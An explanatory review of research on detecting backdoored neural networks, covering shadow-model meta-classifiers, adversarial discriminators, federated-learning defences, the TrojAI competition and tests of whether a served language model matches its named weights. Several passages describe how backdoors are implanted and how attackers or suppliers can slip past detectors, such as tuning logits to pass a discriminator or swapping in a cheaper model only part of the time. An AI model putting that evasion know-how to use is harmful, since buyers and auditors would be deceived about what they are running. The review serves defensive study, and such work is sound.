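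This version takes about half the preparation, and the defender doesn't have to guess what triggers look like. However, the discriminator gets no information about what a backdoor does to the outputs. Training still tunes the queries, but only to make clean models score well, not to find queries on which a backdoored model would respond differently.

The one-class detector's results were erratic. On models that classify electricity customers as homes or businesses, its AUC was 0.94 for one type of trigger and above 0.99 for another. On film-review models, and on digit models with whole-image triggers, its AUC was 0.5 or lower. Xu and colleagues had no explanation for the variation and left the question to later work.

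*A Novel Semi-Supervised Adversarially Learned Meta-Classifier for Detecting Neural Trojan Attacks* (Ghahremani, Jalaly Bidgoly and colleagues, 2023) also used only clean shadow models, but trained the detector inside a generative adversarial network, in which two networks compete. The paper reports that this detector beat earlier ones in almost all its comparisons on digits, photographs and speech commands. The weak results of 2019 may therefore reflect that training method more than clean-only training in general.

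### What the preparation costs

On the digit task, each of the 4,096 shadow models took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card, and the discriminator took 125 seconds, for a total of about 14 hours. Checking a candidate model then took 2.63 milliseconds.

The defender prepares only once per task, so the preparation time per candidate falls as the number of candidates grows. Neural Cleanse, an earlier detector that searches each model for a small patch that switches its answers, took 57 seconds per model and needed no shadow models. At those speeds, MNTD saves time only after about 860 candidates. A marketplace screening every digit classifier it hosts might reach that number, unlike a company checking one download. Xu and colleagues found that 256 shadow models still gave good results, which would cut the preparation to under an hour.

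Universal Litmus Patterns had a similar trade-off in computing time. Checking one network took 10 to 20 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 30 minutes for the team's own variant of Neural Cleanse.

Each shadow model took twelve seconds to train only because the networks were tiny and the dataset had 1,200 images. If each took an hour, training 4,096 of them would take one machine 171 days.

### Which parts have lasted

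Many later detectors still learn from clean and backdoored models that the defender has trained, but some need far fewer of them. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses about 20 of these shadow models and keeps MNTD's trigger formula, small clean dataset and joined outputs. Its queries are pictures from an unrelated dataset, each surrounded by a border of adjustable pixels. The method tunes the border until the model classifies these pictures as accurately as it can, on the theory that a backdoored model adapts badly to a new task. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses the outputs to classify the model as clean or backdoored.

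This saving means more work at inspection time. The tester has to tune a new border for every candidate model without access to its gradients, so each check takes far more than ten queries.

In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) use a distance threshold instead of a trained discriminator. In their scenario, a consumer authority orders a model from a supplier and checks whether the supplier added a backdoor. They set the threshold using 28 models, half of them clean, and flag the candidate if the median distance between its logits and those of each clean model exceeds it.

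They can manage with so few because the authority chooses the training data and knows the exact training recipe, so clean models should differ only by chance. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't know the data or the recipe. The team also found that random noise works poorly as a query. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection on one set of photograph classifiers scored 0.50 with noise and 0.86 with ordinary test images.

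Noise can still be useful if it enters the network at a later layer. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a method that sends random numbers straight into a classifier's final stage, skipping the layers that process the image, and looks for a class with an unusually high average probability. Sarangi and colleagues still tune their queries, but they read the outputs of every layer instead of only the last, which in theory greatly reduces the number of queries needed. Both methods require access to the candidate model's internals.

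A tester with access to the weights can also check a model without querying it. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained a classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored models. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, did the same for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. They reduced each adapter to 20 summary numbers, and a simple classifier labelled every test adapter correctly.

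Petrowitsch and colleagues also do without the collection of labelled models. They compare a fine-tuned language model with the public model it came from and look for words that fine-tuning has made more prominent. This avoids training thousands of shadow models, but the tester needs the weights of both models and has to trust the original.

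## What does adversarial training add?

The shadow models described so far are made by a fixed procedure. The defender draws triggers at random and trains the discriminator once, so the procedure stays the same even if the discriminator keeps missing one kind of backdoor. In adversarial training, the examples change in response to the discriminator. The idea comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues designed in 2014. Their goal was to produce realistic data, so a defender who wants a detector has to change the design considerably.

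### The original game

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random noise u into an artificial example G(u), such as a picture. The discriminator reads real and artificial examples, and D(x) is its estimate of the probability that x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest between them as

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(u)))].

V is high when the discriminator gives real examples high scores and artificial ones low scores. If it gives every real example 0.9 and every artificial one 0.1, V is −0.21. If it gives everything 0.5, V is −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

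Adversarial training alternates between the two networks. The algorithm first holds the generator fixed and takes a few steps to improve the discriminator on a fresh batch of real and artificial examples. It then holds the discriminator fixed and updates the generator once, using backpropagation to work out how the artificial examples should change to look more real. Their training has to stay synchronized, because a generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator can end up producing only a few outputs that happen to score well.

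In theory, the game ends when the generator's examples have the same distribution as the real ones. The best discriminator then outputs ½ for every example and is right half the time. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the proof of convergence assumes training adjusts the generator and discriminator functions directly, but real training adjusts only the networks' weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the usual convergence guarantees do not hold for neural networks. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) argues that some of these games have no stable endpoint.

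### Why a detector has to stop short of the endpoint

The earlier example of the gap between a classifier's two largest logits shows how the discriminator changes as the generator improves. Suppose real gaps are normally distributed around 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the generator's gaps start around 3.0 and move toward 5.0.

| Generator's average gap | Best rule for "artificial" | Best accuracy |
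|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Below 4.0 | 84.1% |
| 4.0 | Below 4.5 | 69.1% |
| 4.5 | Below 4.75 | 59.9% |
| 5.0 | None | 50.0% |

At the start of training, the best discriminator gives a gap of 2.0 a 98% probability of being artificial. By the end, it gives the same gap 50%, although a gap of 2.0 is still just as unusual for a real model. The discriminator can be discarded at this point if the goal was to train the generator, but it no longer works as a detector.

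*Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes the same progression. Early artificial examples are nearly random, so the discriminator's boundary is far from the real data. The boundary tightens as the generator improves, but detection gets worse in the last phase of training, so the most useful discriminator comes from somewhere partway through.

Several older methods try to keep it there. *adVAE* (2019) describes an earlier method that stops the generator before it converges and uses several generators with different objectives. *Fence GAN* (Ngo, Winarto and colleagues, 2019) changed the generator's objective so that its examples lie around the edge of the real data instead of on top of it. *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and Yang, 2017) proved that a good discriminator needs a "bad" generator in a related problem,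 training a classifier with few labels. *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) weakened that condition. Some gap between artificial and real data is necessary, but the generator does not have to cover everything outside the real data.

Even when training stops at the right moment, a discriminator recognises only the kind of sample its generator produced. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) quotes the inventor of GANs as warning that the discriminator is "not a generalized detector of weird things".

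Researchers have also used adversarial training on logits to improve a model instead of inspecting one. Xu, Hsu and Huang (2017), in *Training Shallow and Thin Networks for Acceleration via Knowledge Distillation*, trained a discriminator to tell a large "teacher" network's logits from those of a small "student", and trained the student to produce logits that the discriminator would classify as the teacher's. Adding the discriminator to their other training objectives cut the student's error on CIFAR-10 from 6.44% to 6.09%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists this use of a discriminator among the prevalent approaches to distillation. The method produces a network whose logits look like a trusted model's, which is what someone selling a backdoored model would want. Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues (2022), in *Game of Trojans*, analysed a backdoor detector that reads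 outputs and acts as the discriminator in this kind of adversarial game. They proved that the attacker wins under their assumptions.

### What the defender changes

A defender who wants to keep the discriminator has to control the generator. Here the artificial examples are backdoored models, and the generator is the whole process of choosing a trigger, a target label and a poisoning rate, then training a network. The defender decides which models this process makes next, and the process never has to produce models that look clean.

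The defender can then concentrate on cases the discriminator misses. Suppose it misses 5% of backdoored models with small patches and 40% of those with faint whole-image triggers. In a batch of 1,000 models with the 80:20 mix that MNTD uses, it would miss 40 models with patches and 80 with whole-image triggers. Models with whole-image triggers make up a fifth of the batch but two thirds of the misses, so the next batch should contain more of them. Changing the mix also changes what a given score means, so the defender has to set the threshold afterwards, using models drawn in realistic proportions.

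The defender also keeps the earlier examples in the training set and keeps the discriminator's scores private. An outsider who saw the scores could use them, as a GAN's generator does, to adjust a backdoored model until it passes the check.

### A discriminator-focused scheme for federated learning

Palanisamy Sundar, Li and colleagues (2023) built a scheme of this kind in *GAN-inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning Systems*. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one shared model without pooling their data. Each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients, who train it on their own data and return the change in its weights, called an update. The server then combines the updates into the next shared model. A malicious client can put a backdoor into everyone's model by returning a backdoored update.

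The server needs labelled examples of backdoored updates, so it has clients produce them. In each round, one randomly chosen group trains normally and another group of equal size trains backdoored models. The server assigns each client in the second group its own trigger, specifying the size, shape, colour, position and target class. These clients receive no information about the discriminator's scores, so they cannot use them to get better at fooling it.

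A dishonest client might return a clean update when asked for a backdoored one, which would put a wrong label in the training set. The server therefore tests each backdoor on its own small validation set. It measures the probability the model gives to the target class, inserts the assigned trigger into the same images, and measures again. In the paper's example, the probability of "truck" rises from 0.02 to 0.73, so the backdoor works. On CIFAR-10, an update enters the training set only if the probability is below 0.3 without the trigger and above 0.4 with it.

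The opposite fraud, in which a client passes off a backdoored update as normal, is harder to catch because the server does not know the trigger. For half of the supposedly clean updates, the server compares each weight across clients, sets aside the two largest and two smallest values, and rescales all the values to fit the remaining range. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of the triggers in ten malicious models from mostly 80–90% to below 35%. Some examples labelled clean may therefore still contain a partly working backdoor, but the team considers the effect negligible because malicious clients are a minority.

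A component called the generator controller chooses the triggers. If the discriminator does especially badly on one, the controller assigns the same trigger to a different client in a later round. When the discriminator evaluates an ordinary update, the server multiplies the update by the estimated probability that it is clean, so an update that looks 95% likely to be backdoored keeps 5% of its weight.

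Palanisamy Sundar and colleagues tested the scheme on two image datasets. They split CIFAR-10 among 50 clients, and used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to train 100 clients to detect smiles. A tenth of the clients were malicious. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the shared model misclassifies as the attacker wants, stayed below 8% on both datasets throughout training (the figure is 5% in the paper's conclusion). In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the rate was 2.1% with the scheme and 99.4% with no defence, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 88.3% to 86.9%. The best of four other defences had an attack success rate of 37.1% and lowered accuracy to 78.3%.

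The discriminator took many rounds to become reliable. On CIFAR-10, its precision (the share of flagged updates that were backdoored) was just above 0.6 at round 10 and passed 0.8 by round 30. The paper gives the eventual precision and recall (the share of backdoored updates flagged) as more than "9.8", presumably a misprint for 0.98. On CelebA, precision took nearly 120 rounds to reach 1.

The team also tried triggers outside the range of sizes used in training, such as 2×2 and 7×7 pixels on CIFAR-10. By round 20, the discriminator gave these models an average probability above 0.6 of being backdoored, and the average rose in later rounds. The paper concludes that the discriminator would classify all of them correctly, but an average above 0.6 does not establish that. Like the training triggers, these were coloured patches. The published experiments do not compare the controller with random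 trigger selection, so it is unclear how much repeating the weak cases contributed.

### What would change if it read logits

The discriminator in this scheme takes model updates (changes in weights) as input, not logits, so its results are not evidence that a logit discriminator would do as well.

Reading weights directly works better in federated learning than it would for most buyers, because all the clients start each round from the same model. A given position in their updates therefore refers to the same connection in the network. This isn't true of independently trained networks, which is one reason to read their logits instead.

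To check logits instead, the server would load each update into the shared model, run the updated model on a set of queries and pass the logits to the discriminator. With ten queries and ten classes, the discriminator would read 100 numbers instead of the roughly 11 million weights of the network used for CIFAR-10. It would train much faster, but it could detect only changes that affect the logits for those ten queries.

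A buyer's task is simpler in other ways. The buyer's reference stays the same, whereas the shared model and its clean logits change every round. A buyer who trains all the shadow models also needs no protection against dishonest clients. The test that confirms each backdoor works is still worth keeping, because training can fail to implant one, and models without a backdoor do not belong among the backdoored examples.

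A buyer also has to either deploy a suspicious model whole or hold it back. The server can instead scale down a suspicious update, for example to 40% if its estimated probability of being backdoored is 60%.

### Forgetting, overfitting and unstable updates

A discriminator that trains only on the newest examples can stop detecting earlier ones. Suppose the generator's average gap in the earlier example moves from 3.0 to 7.0, while real gaps stay around 5.0. The best rule changes from flagging gaps below 4.0 to flagging gaps above 6.0, so the discriminator passes models it used to flag. If half of its artificial examples come from each period, the best rule flags gaps below about 3.7 and above about 6.3.

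*On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) attributes the discriminator's forgetting to the training procedure, which gives it no access to the output of earlier generators. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) measured this forgetting by training a discriminator on a series of artificial datasets, produced at successive stages of a generator's training. Accuracy on each dataset dropped steeply once the discriminator began training on the next. A method that discourages changes to weights that were important for earlier datasets reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

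*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) tests the more direct remedy of keeping old examples. Its discriminator compares a teacher language model's written answers with a student's, and half of each training batch comes from a pool of earlier comparisons. The overall loss is therefore at least half the loss on the old examples, so the discriminator cannot do well overall if it forgets them. For example, if the overall loss is 0.1, the loss on the old examples is at most 0.2.

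In one run of 748 updates with the pool, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once, compared with six times in the run without it. Its lowest accuracy was 46.1% with the pool and 41.4% without. The two runs produced different students, so the discriminator may not account for all of the improvement. The pool covered only the last 16 steps, but a defender building a backdoor detector has reason to keep every shadow model, and not just its logits, because changing the queries means running the models again.

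A discriminator can also overfit to one generator. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a discriminator on the answers of a single fixed student, then froze the discriminator and trained the student to score higher on it. After about 300 steps, the student was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that scored well but no longer resembled the teacher's. When they kept updating the discriminator alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

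The same weakness matters for inspection, because a discriminator normally stops learning once it goes into use. Training it against varied architectures, triggers and attack methods leaves fewer gaps to exploit, but attackers can still adapt to the finished discriminator.

The updates can also be unstable. Xu, Hsu and Huang found plain adversarial training on logits slow and erratic, even with two improved versions of the GAN loss. Training became much steadier when the discriminator also had to predict the class of each image. The change fixed another fault. Without it, a student that labelled every dog a cat and every cat a dog could produce the same overall collection of logits as its teacher, and so pass a discriminator that had no information about which image each set of logits came from. MNTD avoids this problem because every position in its list belongs to a particular query.

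Enlarging the discriminator from one layer to three lowered the student's error on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset only slightly, from 26.13% to 25.75%, and a fourth layer made training unstable and raised the error to 27.42%. Ye and colleagues found that their student did worse if either network skipped a preliminary round of training, partly because the discriminator could too easily recognise the answers of a student that had skipped it.

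Much of this instability arises because each network's updates depend on the other's. A defender can avoid most of it by choosing triggers from a list, training the shadow models in the ordinary way, and then retraining the discriminator on the whole collection. This requires training more shadow models in every round.

### How much evidence there is for backdoor detectors

There is little direct evidence that adversarial training improves a discriminator that reads logits to find backdoors. The closest precedent is the GAN-based detector described earlier, but Ghahremani and colleagues trained it only on clean shadow models and used no controller to request more of the backdoors it missed.

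Most recent work takes other approaches. Berta and colleagues found in 2026 that their most reliable check used "adversarial training", but they use the term differently. In their check, the authority asks the supplier to train the candidate on images altered to cause mistakes, which makes the candidate more robust and a backdoor easier to detect. In federated learning, *GShield* (2025) uses no manufactured attacks. It learns what normal updates look like from early rounds assumed to be free of attackers, then filters out later updates that don't fit that pattern.

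A fair test of the controller would give two defenders the same number of shadow models, say 1,000. One would choose every trigger at random, and the other would use half its models for triggers its discriminator had missed so far. Both discriminators would then be tested on the same held-out models, including some with kinds of backdoor that neither had trained on. Without that comparison, a buyer cannot tell whether the extra rounds of training help more than a larger random sample.

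## How reliable is it on triggers and models it has not seen?

A discriminator tends to work best on models that resemble its shadow models. A candidate model may have a different trigger, a trigger implanted in a different way or a different architecture, and the defender usually doesn't know any of this in advance. In published tests, discriminators have worked well on new triggers and much less well on new architectures.

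### Early results on familiar kinds of attack

In 2019, Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on digits, colour photographs (CIFAR-10), speech commands, electricity records and film reviews. For each type of trigger, they trained 256 backdoored candidate models and compared them with 256 clean ones. No shadow model had exactly the same backdoor settings as a candidate, but the triggers for both were drawn at random in similar ways.

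The table gives the AUCs. A localised trigger covers a small patch, a fraction of a second of sound, a few hours of electricity use or a short phrase. A blended trigger is spread faintly over the whole input.

| Task | Trigger | Clean and backdoored shadow models | One-class detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Localised | 0.998 | 0.62 |
| Digits | Blended | Above 0.999 | 0.5 or lower |
| Colour photographs | Localised | 0.92 | 0.64 |
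| Colour photographs | Blended | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Speech commands | Localised | 0.999 | 0.87 |
| Speech commands | Blended | 0.998 | 0.86 |
| Electricity records | Localised | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Electricity records | Blended | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| Film reviews | Localised | 0.89 | 0.5 or lower |

MNTD averaged 0.97 with both kinds of shadow model. The one-class detector's results were too erratic for a defender to rely on for a new task.

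The performance of Neural Cleanse, the patch-searching detector, also varied with the type of data. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.97 on digits and speech, but only 0.54 and 0.57 on colour photographs. It could not handle electricity records or film reviews, because it needs at least three classes.

Kolouri and colleagues trained 8,800 networks for their main tests of Universal Litmus Patterns in 2020. None of the training networks contained the test triggers. For road signs and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the test backdoors also confused different pairs of classes from the training backdoors. If a training network turned stop signs into speed-limit signs, no test network did the same.

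The held-out triggers were still fairly similar to the training triggers. Both came from the same handmade collection, and all the patches within each dataset were the same size.

### Tuned queries against random noise

Kolouri and colleagues repeated the tests with random noise instead of tuned queries. The table of AUCs below covers VGG and ResNet, two families of image networks.

| Candidate models | Ten noise queries | One tuned query | Five tuned queries | Ten tuned queries |
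|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Colour photographs | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Road signs, VGG type | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Road signs, ResNet type | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Noise queries were useful only on digits, where one query did better than ten (AUC 0.94 against 0.86). Extra noise queries give the discriminator more numbers to fit, but not necessarily more information about the backdoor. A single tuned query was also unreliable, but using ten tuned queries instead of five made little difference.

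Tuning the queries mattered more when fewer of the training images were poisoned. By default, Kolouri and colleagues' backdoored training sets contained one poisoned image for every two clean ones, which is a high proportion. For digits, they reduced this in steps to one per hundred. With five tuned queries, detection stayed above 95% at every step. With five noise queries, it fell to almost 60% at the lowest proportion.

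This is encouraging, but it covers only the easiest of their datasets, and attackers can sometimes poison far less of the training data. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded by poisoning as little as 0.005% of it, or one example in 20,000.

Xu and colleagues also found that tuning the queries helped. Without tuning, MNTD's AUC fell by as much as 30%. Their tuned digit queries consisted mostly of small local patterns, while the one-class detector's queries looked more like digits. The team suspected that each set of queries had adapted to the models it was trained on. Most of the backdoored training models had small triggers, while the one-class detector was trained only on clean models.

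### Changing one thing at a time

Xu and colleagues then tested MNTD on candidate models with backdoors outside the range it had trained on. The table compares the resulting AUCs with those for ordinary small patches.

| What changed | Digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (small patches) | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| Trigger shape (five new shapes) | 0.97 to 0.999 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Malicious goal | Above 0.999 | 0.99 |
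| Implanting without the training data | Above 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Backdoor dormant until fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Images used to train the shadow models | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The discriminator was also tested on five new trigger shapes, including an apple, a heart and a watermark. These changed many more pixels than the small squares used in training, which covered at most 25. On colour photographs, four of the five shapes were easier to detect than the squares. An unfamiliar trigger is therefore not necessarily harder to detect, and a large one may leave a stronger trace.

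MNTD also worked well on triggers split into separate pieces. For film reviews, Xu and colleagues used a trigger with "yes" at the start of the review and "oh" at the end, and MNTD scored 0.94, higher than for ordinary phrases.

Universal Litmus Patterns were more sensitive than MNTD to a change in trigger size. When Kolouri and colleagues trained on road-sign models with 7×7 patches and tested on models with 5×5 patches, the AUC was 0.83. It was 0.80 when they trained on 5×5 and tested on 7×7. When the sizes matched, five tuned queries gave an AUC of 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the architecture. MNTD may have adapted better because its training patches varied in size, though the two teams used different datasets.

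In these candidates, the malicious goal was to move each input to the next class, so a 3 became a 4, instead of sending every input to a single class. MNTD detected them almost perfectly. Neural Cleanse's score dropped to about 0.5 because it looks for one class that a small change can move any input into, and these models have no such class.

Xu and colleagues tried two attacks that implant a backdoor without poisoning the original training set. In one, the attacker takes a finished model, generates a trigger suited to it, and retrains it on plausible inputs reconstructed from the model itself. In the other, the attacker releases a model whose backdoor stays dormant until a customer fine-tunes the model for a particular task. MNTD's AUC was at least 0.93 on both attacks. The one-class detector was no better than guessing in three of the four tests.

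A defender may have no data of the kind the candidate model was trained on. To test this case, Xu and colleagues replaced the defender's digits with a different digit collection and the colour photographs with roughly matching classes from Tiny-ImageNet, using rockets and camels in place of aeroplanes and horses, which it lacks. The shadow models trained on this data were poor classifiers, with 82% accuracy on the original digits and 34% on the original photographs. The discriminator still worked on digits, but on photographs its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for small patches and from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended triggers.

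A real candidate may differ from the shadow models in several of these ways at once, and these tests mostly changed one.

### Unfamiliar architectures

Xu and colleagues tested the discriminator on unseen architectures using six network designs and a simpler task, telling dogs from cats. They trained the discriminator on five designs and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each design. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 for ResNet-18 to 0.90 for DenseNet-121.

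Each of these figures comes from only 32 candidates, 16 clean and 16 backdoored. Of the 256 possible pairs of one clean and one backdoored candidate, the discriminator ranked 208 correctly in the worst case and 230 in the best. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.96 for the lowest AUC, so the results do not establish that any of the six designs is harder than another.

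The discriminator also had little training data. The defender trained 64 shadow models for each of the five familiar architectures, or 320 in total (the paper gives 640), compared with 4,096 for each main task. Xu and colleagues expected more shadow models to improve the results. They did not report how MNTD performs on dogs and cats with a familiar architecture, so it is unclear how much of the drop from its usual 0.97 comes from the new architecture.

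Architecture probably matters, though. A discriminator learns which logits are normal for the networks it trained on, and a different architecture can change a clean model's logits more than a backdoor would. Tuned queries may make this worse, because they look nothing like ordinary images and training does not push two accurate classifiers to agree on such inputs.

A discriminator's AUC can stay the same on a new model design even when its threshold performs much worse. Suppose the discriminator uses only a model's average logit gap, and familiar designs match the earlier worked example, with averages of 5.0 for clean models and 4.5 for backdoored ones. A threshold of 4.75 then catches 60% of backdoored models. If both averages are 1 higher in a new design, backdoored models still rank below clean ones as often as before, so the AUC within that design is still 0.64, but the threshold catches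 only 23% of backdoored models. If both averages are 1 lower, the threshold wrongly flags 77% of clean models.

Each of the six dog-and-cat AUCs compares models of a single design, so they would not reveal a shift of this kind. Ranking can also fail. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that MNTD's AUC fell to about 0.5 on road-sign models with unfamiliar architectures. A uniform shift cannot lower the AUC, so the backdoor's trace itself must have looked different.

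Kolouri and colleagues tested smaller changes in architecture. They trained queries on one fixed VGG or ResNet design, then tried them on 600 VGG-type and 400 ResNet-type road-sign models of varying depth and width. The queries still worked on these variants. They worked less well across the two families, so the team recommended training them on the same type of architecture as the model being checked.

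A buyer who has downloaded a model can usually train shadow models with the same architecture, because the model's files specify it. Each new architecture requires a new set of shadow models. A customer of a cloud service may not know which architecture to use.

### The TrojAI programme's hidden tests

Xu and colleagues and Kolouri and colleagues each designed both the detector and the attacks it faced. The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, separated these roles. According to its final report, published in January 2026 by Reese and colleagues, the test teams produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models covered image classification, object detection, language, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity.

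Each round of the competition normally had three sets of models. Research teams received a labeled training set and submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on a hidden test set inside virtual machines with no network connection. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so a team could have adjusted its detector to the test set by watching its score. NIST kept a third set, the holdout set, to check for this.

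The competing teams mostly settled on two strategies, and neither was a logit discriminator.

Weight analysis looks for signs of tampering in a model's parameters without running the model. One team calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values, and trained a classifier on them to separate clean models from backdoored ones. This method is fast. Its AUC was 0.99 in two malware-detection rounds, but 0.72 in a third and 0.75 for object detection. Weight analysis is harder on large models because an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes.

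**Trigger inversion** tries to reconstruct the trigger. The detector starts with some clean inputs and a possible target class, then uses the model's gradients to adjust a patch or phrase until the model assigns those inputs to that class. If a small change works on nearly all of them, the model is suspect. The detector repeats the search for other classes, then has to distinguish real triggers from the accidental weaknesses that clean models also have.

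Neural Cleanse was an early version of this idea, and later versions narrowed the search. TopoTrigger, for example, favours compact patches over scattered pixels and looks for several different candidates in case the first is wrong.

Trigger inversion needs far more computing time than weight analysis and can miss triggers that are large or variable, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition. A team from Purdue University used it in eleven image and text rounds and got AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96. Another team using the same general strategy got AUCs between 0.61 and 0.95, so the results depend heavily on how well a team adapts it to each round.

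One team tried a detector based on outputs. The team recorded how an object-detection model misclassified objects in images containing possible triggers, then used a second network to evaluate the pattern of mistakes. The method's AUC was 0.76 in a round where the best trigger-inversion detector reached 0.93.

TrojAI's results are therefore only indirect evidence about logit discriminators. Weight-analysis classifiers are the closest comparison because they also learn from labelled clean and backdoored models. One such classifier had an AUC of 0.96 in an object-detection round with two architectures and one dataset. The same method scored 0.52 in the next object-detection round, which had three architectures and various datasets, even though the team trained it on models from that round.

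### Overfitting and weak transfer

Some detectors in the competition overfitted to their training models. In the image-classification round of February 2021, one team made three submissions in a row that did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training models but much better on the hidden ones, where it met the round's target. Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams had also overfitted to the test set, since scores there were not much better than on the holdout set.

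All three sets in a round came from the same pool of models, so even a good holdout score is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a different pool. To measure transfer, the test teams ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other rounds. Every model in these rounds classified artificial traffic signs, so the task barely changed.

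Detectors still transferred poorly between rounds. The best August detectors did slightly better than guessing on the December models and poorly on the February ones. One team's detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the August and February ones, and another's did well only on the February ones. The clearest improvement came from a team whose February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

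Transfer between domains was even harder. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work for images often fail for language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their detectors each time.

Detection also depended on the properties of the model being checked. Detectors often performed similarly across well-known architectures, presumably because the training sets included them, but teams did poorly on newer ones. The number of training epochs, the batch size and the learning rate also affected detection. This matters for a logit discriminator because a buyer rarely knows these settings.

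Training on more example models can improve accuracy. TopoTrigger's final classifier gained about 10% in accuracy for every tenfold increase in the number of models it trained on. At that rate, a defender with 100 example models would need 10,000 to gain about 20%.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most of the backdoors in these tests worked nearly every time the trigger appeared. But if thousands of people use a model, or the attacker can try repeatedly, a trigger that works a third of the time may be enough. Such a trigger also takes fewer poisoned examples and might leave a fainter trace.

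TrojAI's test teams excluded backdoored models from the competition when the trigger was not effective enough. Reese and colleagues describe two experiments with these models.

One test used models that answer questions about a passage of text. The competition had rejected these models because their triggers didn't produce the attacker's answer reliably enough. It required a reliability score above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The test teams ran every detector submitted to that round on the rejected models, and the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

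The other experiment used large language models. The competition had required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time, and four detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the original test set. On 12 models with less effective triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. The exact figures are uncertain with so few models, but they show that a detector can score perfectly on reliable backdoors and still do poorly when the triggers work less often.

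### Combining detectors

Combining detectors can improve accuracy when they make different mistakes. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory tested combining detectors on TrojAI's first eleven rounds. They took the best detector from each team, provided it was at least slightly better than guessing, and trained a set of decision trees to combine the scores. The combination had a lower cross-entropy loss than the best single detector in ten of the eleven rounds. In one language round, the loss fell from 0.252 to 0.134, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the correct answer from 78% to 87%.

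Some of that gain may come from better-calibrated scores rather than better detection. A combining model can correct overconfident or underconfident scores without changing their ranking. Comparing AUCs would separate the two effects.

In a separate analysis, Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, as one would expect if different approaches make different mistakes. The combinations were consistently best on the test sets of three image-classification rounds, but their results on the holdout sets varied. The model that combines the detectors is also trained on examples, so it can overfit as the detectors can.

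## How can harmless differences be told from tampering, and when should a model be held back?

Any detector or combination of detectors produces a score, and someone then has to decide what to do with the model. A high score can come from a backdoor, but also from a different graphics card, a rounding setting or an unfamiliar training recipe. These harmless causes are easiest to study when a supplier says which model it is running, because a tester can compare the service with a trusted copy of that model.

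### Checking that a served model is the one named

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied a two-sample test to written replies. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and the trusted copy, collects about ten replies to each prompt from both, and counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If replies from the same source agree more often than replies from different sources, the service is probably running a different model, or running the same model differently.

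With 25 prompts and a 5% false positive rate, the test detected compressed and watermarked versions of five models at a median rate of 77.4%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, the team tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Some services differed from Meta's published weights as much as an entirely different model would.

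In 2025, Cai and colleagues found that the same test was much weaker. Its detection rate stayed below 20% on smaller models compressed to 8-bit numbers. On larger models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the compressed version, so a supplier could avoid detection by substituting the cheaper model only some of the time.

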